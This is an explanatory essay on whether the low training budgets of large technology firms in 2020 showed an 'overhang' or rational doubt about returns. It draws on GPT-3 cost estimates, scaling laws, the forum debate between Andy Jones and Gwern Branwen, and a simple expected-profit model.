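# Whether low AI training budgets in 2020 showed an overhang or rational doubt about returns

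## What AI models cost to train in 2020, and why the figures caused a dispute

In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that continues text that a user gives it. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of the same general design, and it could translate, answer trivia questions and do small sums although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. Public estimates of its training cost ran from about five to twenty million dollars, which was a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a large technology company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook all had far more money than OpenAI, and Google researchers had invented the kind of neural network that GPT-3 uses, but none of the four companies had published a model of that kind and size.

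Some observers concluded that these firms were missing a large opportunity because they did not believe that bigger models would keep improving. Others replied that the budgets were a sensible response to uncertain commercial returns. Both sides relied on the same few figures, which do not all include the same costs.

### Parameters, compute and the training run

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and they start out random. A neural language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To train the model, a developer feeds in a passage, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The developer repeats this for billions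 of tokens. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, averaged over a lot of text. A network that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3. At one in five the loss is about 1.6, and with perfect prediction it would be zero.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. A language model of the GPT type needs roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, make the prediction, and about four more work out the corrections. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is a little over 3 × 10^23 operations. Researchers often quote compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine doing 10^15 operations a second does in a day,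 and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

The training run is the one-off computation that produces a model's parameters. The parameters then stay fixed, and using the model takes only the prediction step, which takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training. Using the model costs far less than training it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, put the electricity for generating 100 pages of text at around 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents. A developer therefore pays nearly all its costs before it has any customers, and can spread them over as many customers as it finds.

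### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Brown and colleagues kept its architecture almost unchanged and made everything bigger.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books, Wikipedia and other text |
| Compute for the training run | tens of petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days |

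The larger model was better at prediction, as expected, but its few-shot learning surprised people. A user could put a few worked examples into the text, and GPT-3 would handle a new case the same way, with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a meeting of researchers who found it remarkable that such abilities came from only a larger model and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

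The results were still uneven. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, GPT-3 answered 71% of questions correctly when given a few examples, more than systems tuned for the test. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. Early in 2020, it was still an open question how much scale would help, as results on LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, illustrate. The second of two earlier record holders was twice the size of the first but scored only 1.5% higher, and one group of researchers had concluded that growing hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples and to 86% with them.

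### What the scaling-law paper measured

OpenAI had some reason to expect this. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had asked how far the loss falls when a developer simply uses more of everything. They trained many networks, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured each network's loss on text that they had kept out of the training data. They varied model size, data and compute, and found that the loss follows a power law in each, so long as neither of the other two is the bottleneck. Writing *L* for loss, *N* for parameters and *C* for compute (with the best split of compute between a bigger model and more text), the fits are:

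*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076) and *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

With exponents that small, the loss falls slowly. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.79, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. But the gains were very regular. The ratio of the network's depth to its width hardly mattered, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. GPT-3 was in part a test of the extrapolation. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of model, extended the trend by two orders of magnitude in compute, and found at most a slight bend in the curve.

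By the middle of 2020, developers could predict fairly well the loss a model would reach with a given amount of compute, but nobody could predict as well how useful a model with that loss would be. GPT-3's scores on many tests rose smoothly as the loss fell, but nobody had forecast how large a model had to be for few-shot learning to become practical. Neither paper estimated what customers would pay for a model with a loss one fifth lower.

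### What counts as the training budget

The GPT-3 paper reports how much compute training used but not what it cost. Most dollar figures in circulation are outsiders' estimates, in which "training budget" can mean at least three things.

The narrowest measure of training cost is computer time for the final run alone. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this arithmetic), estimated this cost at $4.6 million for GPT-3. He divided the model's total operations by the theoretical speed of Nvidia's V100 chip, which gave 355 years of work for a single chip, and multiplied by Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour. OpenAI's actual bill may have been quite different, because the estimate uses a vendor's list price and a speed real training may not match, and OpenAI used a cluster that Microsoft provided.

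The figure most people quoted came from Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong that set off much of the dispute. Jones put the compute at $5 million, based on the price of chips. V100s at $10,000 each, written off over a year, come to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, the run's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would cost about $3.6 million, so his $5 million is a loose round number. He also calculated a floor of $25 per petaflop/s-day for cheap consumer chips, which would bring the same run below $100,000, but he strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it.

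A broader definition of training cost includes pilot models, failed attempts and later evaluation. The seven smaller models in the GPT-3 paper took about 515 petaflop/s-days in total, a seventh of the main run, and these are only the ones OpenAI published. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University, estimated that compute over a model's whole development is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. GPT-3's multiple was probably towards the low end, since OpenAI could use scaling laws to plan one big run from many small ones. It also did not repeat the main run after a bug in the data filter left some benchmark questions in the training text. Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining on a corrected dataset was infeasible because of the cost.

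For staff, Jones guessed "maybe another $10m in labour" from the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI, which made the project total $15 million, two-thirds of it wages. Cottier and colleagues got a smaller share. They assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model, at a median of $330,000 a year including equity, and found that staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs across GPT-3 and three later models. They estimated that hardware for all of GPT-3's development cost $4 million. With their range of staff shares, that implies a total of perhaps $6 million to $9 million. A third total, about $20 million, is attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A commenter brought it into the dispute, recalling it from memory and unsure where Altman had said it. It would fit with Jones's guess, but it is hearsay.

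Part of the spread comes from accounting. The $4 million is an amortised cost, which covers only the value the chips lost while they were working on the project. Cloud rental prices give figures about twice as high on average. A firm without a spare cluster needs much more money at the start. Finishing 355 chip-years of work in one month takes over 4,000 V100s, which cost more than $40 million at Jones's price, although the firm keeps the chips afterwards. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final run cost $40 million on the amortised method and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

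### The gap, and four ways to explain it

Jones compared his $15 million estimate for the GPT-3 project with the spending of the largest firms. By his rough count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital equipment. Each firm's yearly total was about 2,700 times his estimate for GPT-3. If that estimate were ten times too low, the project would still have taken less than half a percent of one firm's total. He thought it entirely plausible that a firm would spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger, and $1 billion would have been 2.5% of the total.

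This shows that the firms could have paid for larger training runs, but not whether those runs would have been worth the money. An outside observer can't tell from a small budget alone whether a firm missed a worthwhile investment or had good reason to doubt the returns.

One explanation is that the gap was an overhang, Jones's word for a state in which people have long been able to build far more powerful AI but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. This describes 2020 only if three things are true. First, the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally capable mainly through more parameters, data and compute, must be right for at least the next few increases in size. Second, the evidence for it must have been good enough that a firm could have known. Third, the firms must have disbelieved it. The essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The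 Scaling Hypothesis*, held that this was true of Google Brain, Google's in-house AI laboratory, and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google's parent company owns. If all three are true, the budgets were low because the firms were mistaken, and a smaller firm with more conviction could profit from their mistake.

The rival explanation is that firms rationally doubted the returns. A firm might have accepted every curve in the scaling-law paper and still declined to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, because its expected profit also depended on guesses about whether lower loss would lead to a product, what people would pay for it, and how much of that money the developer would keep once competitors had trained similar models. Economists call this last question appropriability, and the fraction the developer keeps is its capture share. Waiting is also valuable when chips get cheaper every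 year and a firm can learn for free from other people's experiments whether the next step works. On this explanation, the firms were right to hold back given what they knew, even if large models later turned out to be worth a great deal.

Both accounts treat a company as a single decision-maker, which large companies are not. Some researchers at a firm may have seen the opportunity while the firm did nothing because of how it allocated its chips, what it rewarded people for, or who had to approve large projects. This organizational inertia differs from an overhang because people at the firm already knew of the opportunity, and from rational doubt because nobody weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the project. A firm that already earns large profits may also have less to gain from a new product that would reduce them. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it is harder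 to classify because holding back for that reason can be profitable.

Building much larger models in 2020 might also have been good for society but a poor investment for any one company. Users, rival developers and other industries might have received most of the benefit while the developer paid the whole cost. In that case, companies left a large opportunity unused without misjudging their own interests.

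## The claim that firms underinvested because they did not believe in scaling

Andy Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on 27 July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. The overhang he described worried him, because any firm that noticed it could spend the money and produce something much more capable than anyone expected. Most of the post consists of rough cost estimates, and the argument that ties them together has four premises:

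1. Developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3.
2. Such a system would be worth far more than it cost.
3. Several large technology firms could easily pay for it.
4. They had not built it because nobody in charge had realised that it was possible and valuable.

Jones concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms, on a timescale of months.

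### How well Jones supported the premises

Jones's strongest arguments were about money. He compared GPT-3's cost with the firms' yearly spending, and he pointed to Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, which was raising investment in rounds of $2 billion for a technology he thought was much further from the market. But Waymo knew what it would sell, and the main doubt was whether self-driving cars would work. With a very large language model, it was also unclear what the product would be.

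He considered several obstacles to building the larger system. A model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, and he reckoned that the 130 million books in existence hold more words than that. Chips were a tighter limit. He estimated that GPT-3 had used the equivalent of 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a single project a hundred times larger would take roughly a whole quarter's supply, and several firms trying at once could exhaust it. Networking 500,000 chips would be much harder than networking 500, but he said he didn't know enough about distributed training to judge how serious this was. He also noted that the scaling trend might break down not far beyond GPT-3.

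He thought that developers could eventually get round most of these problems. But he wrote that new chip production, better networking methods and a way to handle longer passages of text might each take more than a few months. That fits badly with his forecast, because given the constraints he listed, a firm that became convinced in July 2020 would probably still have needed a year or two.

Jones gave the least support to the premise about value. He called GPT-3 the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value". When a reader asked for a more detailed source on applications, the replies pointed to a collection of examples on the forum and to OpenAI's website, and one person remarked that the forum's examples were mostly clever rather than commercial. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could produce about 500 pages of text per dollar, and that a model a thousand times larger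 would cost about $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer. These estimates answer the possible objection that the models would be too expensive to use, but they don't show how many pages customers would buy. He mentioned that competition between similar models could drive profits towards zero, but doubted that this would matter while there were so many human-run systems to replace.

One commenter couldn't think what Google would use GPT-3 for. It probably cost much more to run than whatever Gmail used to predict text, and whoever approved the $15 million would have to believe in a large market. Another answered that Google could use it to summarise web pages and advertisements in a form its search and ad systems could use, and that an improvement there ought to be worth billions at Google's scale. A third pointed out that Google already used BERT, an earlier language model of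 its own, in search. The value of a much larger model therefore depended on how much better than BERT it would be at that job, and nobody in the discussion had an estimate.

In another exchange, a reader suggested there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right for the next five years. Massive computing power would have improved the algorithms of 1997 without making them useful, and the same might be true of the algorithms of 2020. The reply was that, even granting the 30%, a firm would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%, for the chance to be first to market with a trillion-dollar technology.

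Taken literally, the reply implies an expected return of $700 billion on $1 billion. But this calculation uses the 70% chance that Google was wrong about scale in general as the chance that one project succeeds, arrives first and keeps the whole trillion dollars. If a billion-dollar project instead had a 2% chance of producing the technology, and its developer would keep 2% of the value, the expected return would be $400 million, less than the project's cost. In 2020 nobody could rule out either the low figures or the high ones.

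### Branwen's version: firms saw the evidence and rejected it

The premise that nobody had realised what was possible drew an immediate objection in the comments that the people at Google who had invented the transformer, GPT-3's design, weren't stupid and had perhaps already trained such models and kept quiet. Gwern Branwen replied that as far as he could tell they had no such model, because Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way people at OpenAI did. He reworked the reply into a section of *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

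He argued that Google Brain was too practical and short-term for such speculation, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, on the model of an animal brain. OpenAI, in his view, was betting, like a startup, that it knew an important truth its rivals dismissed. He thought the rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily, since the necessary budgets were trivial next to those of projects like Waymo, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions" and were too set in their views to admit a mistake before it was too late.

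Jones and Branwen both blamed underinvestment on firms' beliefs about scaling, but they made nearly opposite forecasts from the same facts. Jones treated scaling as an opportunity that firms had overlooked and should act on after GPT-3's very public demonstration, so he expected much larger projects within months. Branwen thought firms had seen the evidence and rejected it. Such firms will probably find reasons to reject new evidence too, and he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

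Much of Branwen's evidence for disbelief came from researchers' public behavior, including their disdain for scaling on Twitter, the criticism of each OpenAI release from GPT-1 onwards, and the kinds of papers each lab published. This is reasonable evidence of what researchers thought, but weaker evidence about the executives who approved budgets, who may have had other reasons for keeping them low.

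He also had a historical precedent. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers powerful enough for serious AI would exist long before their owners let AI researchers use them, because the owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. Branwen found that this was still largely true in 2020. Almost all the deep-learning research he could find that used Summit, an American government supercomputer, was in materials science and biology. So it is quite normal for a capability to go unused. This doesn't show that the owners were wrong, though, since they had other valuable work for the machines.

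AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute by OpenAI's estimate, and GPT-3 took only about twice as much. Nobody was going to pay for a Go program, so a company that would spend that much compute on one can't have passed up a model like GPT-3 simply because it saw no revenue. It must have expected less from language models than from games, or cared less about them. This seems like the best evidence in Branwen's essay that firms did not believe in scaling. However, the publicity from a famous match can be worth what the program cost. Branwen notes that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reputedly cost a little over $5 million in its final version, and that the $100 million sometimes given as its cost seems to be an estimate of what the publicity was worth.

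Two other passages in *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggest that doubts about scaling were reasonable. Branwen admits that GPT-3 surprised him. He had thought the results of half a dozen earlier large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, suggested that the gains from scale were already starting to flatten, and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He followed this research closely and was more sympathetic to scaling than most. If he could read the public record that way in early 2020, an executive could reasonably have done the same. Branwen also knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers the scale at which GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what a still larger model would learn.

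In the other passage, Branwen remarks that OpenAI had little to regret if it was wrong about scaling, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods. So OpenAI could sensibly bet on scaling at odds that a well-funded competitor would turn down. Two laboratories with the same confidence in scaling might therefore have spent very different amounts, and an outsider comparing their budgets would wrongly conclude that only one of them believed in it.

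### Three claims inside the word "overhang"

"Overhang" had other meanings before and after Jones used it. *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, uses it for a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than older ones did. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, noted that people have also used it to mean that a trained model is cheap to run. Someone else proposed that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that last definition there was plainly an overhang in 2020, but the definition doesn't address whether scaling up would have been worthwhile.

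Jones's use of "overhang" combines three claims: that firms could build a much stronger system, that building it would be profitable, and that firms knew this. His explanation of the low budgets requires the first two to be true and the third to be false. Other combinations of true and false would explain the same budgets differently.

| Could firms build it? | Would it pay? | Did firms know it would pay? | What a low budget then means |
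| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Overhang in Jones's sense |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Organizational inertia, or a decision to wait |
| Yes | Not on the evidence of the time | No, since there was nothing to know | Rational doubt |
| No | No | Irrelevant | A technical limit |

"It would pay" has to mean here that a careful analyst in 2020 would have expected the developer itself to profit. Anyone who says the firms made a mistake has to show that the evidence available then already favoured spending.

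Jones's evidence is mostly about whether firms could build and afford a larger model, and Branwen's is mostly about what researchers believed. Neither gives much evidence that a larger model would have been profitable, which is what would distinguish an overhang from rational doubt.

A firm can know about a change and still be slow to act on it, and the discussion under Jones's post contains an example. One participant thought that any executive would ask why a competitor had a capability that their own firm lacked. Another replied that traditional carmakers had moved slowly even though it had been easy for fifteen years to think that they should switch to electric cars. A third agreed, adding that no one had seriously doubted that petrol cars were on their way out, but that firms always expected the change to be far enough off that they needed only a small research programme.

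The comparison is a good one, but it weakens the disbelief explanation, because if the carmakers accepted that electric cars would win, their problem wasn't disbelief. Branwen comes close to the same idea when he adapts St Augustine's prayer to describe how people respond to scaling. His version, "grant me scale & compute—but not yet", implies that they already believe in it.

*Are we in a coding overhang?*, a forum post from December 2025, applies Jones's question to AI programming tools. A commenter thought the answer was yes because developers could greatly improve the software around existing models, but that does not establish how much the improvement would earn.

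### What a low budget can tell an observer

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a small budget should count for. The rule, applied to two competing explanations, is that

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is under one explanation ÷ how likely it is under the other).

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The figures below are invented to show how this works. Suppose an observer in early 2020 thinks a large firm may disbelieve in scaling, rationally doubt the returns, or be convinced that a very large model would be highly profitable. The observer then learns that the firm's training budgets are small.

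| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a small budget if true | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disbelief in scaling | 40% | 95% | 50% |
| Rational doubt about returns | 40% | 90% | 47% |
| Conviction that it would pay | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The small budget nearly rules out the possibility that the firm was convinced, but it barely separates disbelief from rational doubt. The probability of disbelief rises from 40% to 50%, and the probability of rational doubt rises almost as much, because a firm that doubts the returns is also very likely to spend little. The odds of disbelief against rational doubt therefore move only from even to about 1.06 to 1. Comparing a $15 million project with $40 billion a year of spending seems like strong evidence because it nearly eliminates the convinced firm, and someone who considered only disbelief would think it confirmed their view.

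Changing the assumed probabilities would not make small budgets much stronger evidence. Rational doubt is by definition a reason to spend little, so a small budget must be likely under it, and no rival explanation can make one more than certain. Adding more firms doesn't help much either. Four firms with small budgets, treated as independent, give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.24 to 1, and the firms weren't independent, since their researchers read the same papers and met at the same conferences. Organizational inertia or a shortage of chips would also make small budgets likely.

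### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal proposals would be much more informative than budgets because they might show why a manager refused to fund a very large model. The refusal alone fits both disbelief in scaling and doubt about returns. A manager who wrote that models would stop improving as they grew did not believe in scaling, while one who accepted the scaling curves but asked who would buy the result, or wanted to wait for cheaper chips, doubted the returns.

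Suppose we would have a 60% chance of finding a written refusal on technical grounds if disbelief in scaling was the cause, and a 15% chance if doubt about returns was. Finding one such document would move even odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that disbelief was the cause. The budgets of four firms would shift the odds far less. If nobody ever made a proposal, that would suggest researchers had no interest or had learned not to ask. If managers agreed with a proposal but the firm never carried it out, inertia would be the best explanation.

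People's stated reasons are not fully reliable. A manager who thinks an idea is foolish may find it more polite to blame the budget, and one who is guarding a budget may find it easier to attack the science. The timing also matters. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay from May 2022, Branwen recalls that when GPT-3 came out, the common view was that the paper was disappointing because a huge increase in size had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. He recalls that half a year later, after months of people trying the model, researchers were rushing to explain that they had predicted it all along. What researchers and executives wrote before June 2020 about why their laboratories weren't training larger models is therefore much better evidence than what they remembered afterwards.

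GPT-3 was something like an experiment on the firms, because they learned a lot from it about what a large model could do and rather little about what customers would pay for one. We would expect a firm that had simply not noticed the opportunity to respond quickly with a much bigger model, and one dogmatically opposed to scaling to dismiss the result and carry on as before. If firms mainly doubted that they could make money from large models, we would expect cheap imitations, perhaps a model of similar size to keep up, followed by larger spending as evidence of revenue came in.

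Branwen proposed watching whether organisations that were not already training large models would start to, or would keep dismissing scaling. By 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he found that nobody had built another model near its size, or even one larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. He counted only dense models, which use every parameter in every prediction. Google had built a translation model with 600 billion parameters, but it used only some of them at a time, and Branwen thought such models probably learned less than dense models with the same number of parameters.

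Five months is a short time to approve, build and publish a project of this kind, so the lack of published projects shows little more than that firms did not rush. It counts against Jones's version, in which firms only needed someone to point out the opportunity. But it doesn't show whether firms dogmatically rejected scaling or were cautious about commercial returns, since neither kind of firm would have published such a project that autumn.

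### How Jones and Branwen revised their views

Jones was the first to change his mind. Nine months after his post, a reader pointed out that nobody had publicly attempted anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that he now found the post "shrill" and wished he had made more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months of the post.

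He attributed part of the error to assuming that his own reaction to GPT-3 was close to typical. GPT-3 had changed his views enormously, and he came to see his reaction as an extreme outlier. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move their career into AI safety, even among people he would have expected to respond as he did. He still thought there was an overhang and that firms could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but he had concluded that persuading the people who held the money was much harder than he had thought. He added that he was not unhappy about this.

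This revision preserves the claim about building and affording larger models but quietly changes the explanation of why nobody was doing it. The explanation in July 2020 was that no one had realised what was possible. By the spring of 2021 the people with the budgets had seen GPT-3 and were still unconvinced, and Jones treated this as a problem of persuasion. Perhaps it was, but the same facts would also fit if executives understood the argument and did not believe its premise about value.

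Branwen first revised his view about a year after GPT-3, when a reader in another forum discussion asked whether GPT-3 had used up the available overhang. He answered that it had used up only the part that a company can cover from an ordinary computer-science research budget. He thought far greater progress was possible but would need much larger sums, which he compared to a tenth of the cost of a failed drug candidate. He said such projects were lacking because nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling, wanted to commit the resources, or felt close to a race. He added that OpenAI was resting on its laurels while it turned into a software business.

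Only one of those three reasons is disbelief. An unwillingness to commit the resources could just as well be doubt about returns, and a firm that isn't in a race has good reason to wait for cheaper chips. His remark about OpenAI is also awkward for his original theory, because OpenAI did believe in scaling and hadn't moved on to a much larger model either. OpenAI is an imperfect test because it lacked a rich parent company. It had already needed to set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for scaling, so it may have wanted a larger model and been unable to afford one. Even so, belief was clearly not enough to produce a big budget.

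In 2022 a commenter on Jones's post asked what Branwen now thought of the large laboratories. He replied that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved "enormously" towards scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. Facebook's laboratory puzzled him. Its researchers weren't blind and the company was buying plenty of hardware, but it seemed to be adopting scaling grudgingly because nothing else gave results worth publishing. He now suspected that constraints imposed from the top were the larger obstacle at the two Google laboratories, since neither seemed able to release products and researchers kept leaving for startups.

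### Whether the quick conversion supports the disbelief explanation

The shift to very large models after GPT-3 supports part of this claim. Google had the money, chips and people both before and after GPT-3, and the main change was the evidence that very large models work. If its laboratories had been sure of that in 2019, they would have learned little from GPT-3. So some doubt about scaling was probably holding them back. Doubts about revenue alone would not explain the shift as well, unless the firms also learned a lot about revenue in those two years.

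Firms that drop a belief within two years on good evidence don't look very dogmatic. Branwen had described these organisations as too hidebound to change until it was too late, which is hard to reconcile with his 2022 statement that he hadn't really expected anything but a move towards scaling once the results kept coming. The later statement makes the laboratories look like ordinary sceptics who changed their minds when the evidence changed, as Branwen himself had done about the 100-billion-parameter mark. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the most valuable single fact about the atomic bomb was that building one was possible. If the same holds for large language models, GPT-3 gave OpenAI's competitors evidence they could not have had before, and their earlier caution is easier to excuse.

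The motive for the conversion is also unclear, because GPT-3 changed firms' beliefs and their competitive position at the same time. A laboratory might train its own large model because it now accepted the scaling hypothesis, because its researchers would otherwise leave, or because a rival had become the centre of attention. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen described large models as merely a requirement for research on language and vision, which fits the competitive explanation at least as well as a change in belief. He also wrote there that scaling was still a minority position and that most deep-learning researchers had no interest in it, so laboratories had started to build large models while most of the field remained unpersuaded.

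Between 2020 and 2022, the laboratories converted to a scale at which, as Branwen predicted in the same essay, spending $10 million on a training run would become an ordinary operating expense. Jones had been writing about projects of $1 billion or more. A firm can take up the smaller projects while doubting the larger ones, so the conversion gives little evidence about whether firms were right to hold back from the much larger sums.

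In a note added to that essay in 2025, Branwen says his most important wrong prediction was that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, panicked those companies into releasing their own chatbots, and in his view nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would be. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and told DeepMind to build a competitor. By Branwen's account, both laboratories had accepted scaling well before that, so Google's management seems to have acted because it had proof that the public wanted the product.

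## When a small training budget is the profitable choice

A firm deciding on a large training run can write down what it expects to earn:

expected profit = *p* × *V* × *s* − *C*

A larger model is worth building when *psV* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model is good enough to sell, *V* is the value it would then create for its users, *s* is the share of that value the developer keeps, and *C* is the cost of producing it, including experiments and staff. If a model has a 50% chance of creating $10 billion of value and its developer would keep a fifth of that, the expected payoff is $1 billion, so the model is worth building for $500 million but not for $2 billion.

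*V* should count only what the new model adds to what the firm could already sell or use, which for Google in 2020 included BERT. *C* should include the value of other projects that would lose chips and researchers. The formula leaves out risk aversion, which seems fair here because losing $1 billion would hurt a firm that spends $40 billion a year but wouldn't endanger it.

Because the first three factors are multiplied together, a firm that halves its estimate of each cuts the expected payoff to an eighth. So a firm that is only moderately sceptical about scaling, customers and competition can still be right to turn the project down.

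### Whether a much larger model would work

The strongest technical evidence for scaling came with a warning. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves, but they noticed that two of the curves could not both continue. They found it most efficient to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model and let the training text grow only as roughly *C*^0.26, where *C* is compute. With ten thousand times the compute, a developer would use only about eleven times as much text. They also found that when text is scarce, the loss falls only as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. Together, these results imply that the loss of a model short of text falls roughly as *C*^(−0.03), which is slower than the *C*^(−0.05) of the main law. With enough compute, the main law therefore predicts a lower loss than the text allows.

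They calculated that the two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the crossing could be ten times lower or higher. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of that amount. A project a hundred times larger would need 364,000, which is above even the top of their range. At Jones's figure of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, the laws might stop holding after $10 million of computer time, or anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. So an executive looking for evidence to support a $1 billion run would have found that the people who discovered the trend did not expect it to last that far.

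Jones listed this in *Are we in an AI overhang?* as one of his constraints. He suspected that the limit came from testing on passages of only 1,024 tokens, but thought it more likely that he was misunderstanding something. A commenter replied that the crossing point was very vague, that GPT-3 was still on the trend, and that its longer passages had probably pushed the limit further away. The commenter's argument was reasonable, but in 2020 both views were informed guesses. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training large models on too little text, which undercut the original calculation.

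Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured, more hopefully, that the loss at the crossing point, about 1.7, might be close to the real unpredictability of human writing. In that case the curve would flatten because the model had learned nearly everything it could from text, and small improvements near that limit might make a large practical difference. They said it was important to investigate whether lowering the loss would keep improving performance on real language tasks.

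The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, doubted that it would, and wrote immediately after the GPT-3 paper came out that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". Writing as nost (2021), the blogger later set out the argument at length in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a July 2021 draft published that November with a warning that some of it no longer seemed right. The draft shows how a well-informed person could accept the scaling curves and still doubt the conclusion, though it was written too late to be evidence of what firms were thinking in 2020.

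nost broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, it might fall all the way to the true unpredictability of text, and a model that predicted text that well would have most human abilities. nost accepted all of that. The disagreement was over the fourth step, that each affordable increase in size makes the model noticeably smarter. If it takes one more factor of ten to get a much more capable model, a firm should care about the curve, but if it takes a hundred factors of ten, the curve is irrelevant to any budget.

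nost's main evidence was a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, after BERT-Large had some extra training on examples of the task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that OpenAI's tests could not bring out, or the extra size had bought very little, and nost thought nobody knew which. The tests also mixed up two kinds of improvement. When a larger model scores higher on translation, it may translate better, or it may simply be better at guessing that the tester wants a translation. Experiments by another forum member, janus, suggested that the second explanation accounted for at least some of the gains. On nost's view, scaling mostly made abilities that were already present in small models more reliable.

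Later models have proved far more capable than nost expected, and on publication nost had already added a note about early results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. More important for a firm, though, is that nost's doubt was about general intelligence. nost expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal" and to automate the routine language tasks that GPT-3 could almost do. A firm that agreed should have put *p* quite high for a model it could sell and low for a model that could replace most human work, and *V* is very different for the two.

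### What the output would be worth

In July 2020 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the press that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much" and that the model "still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). This is more believable than the same remark from a competitor because he had a product to sell, though he may also have wanted to lower expectations before customers tried it.

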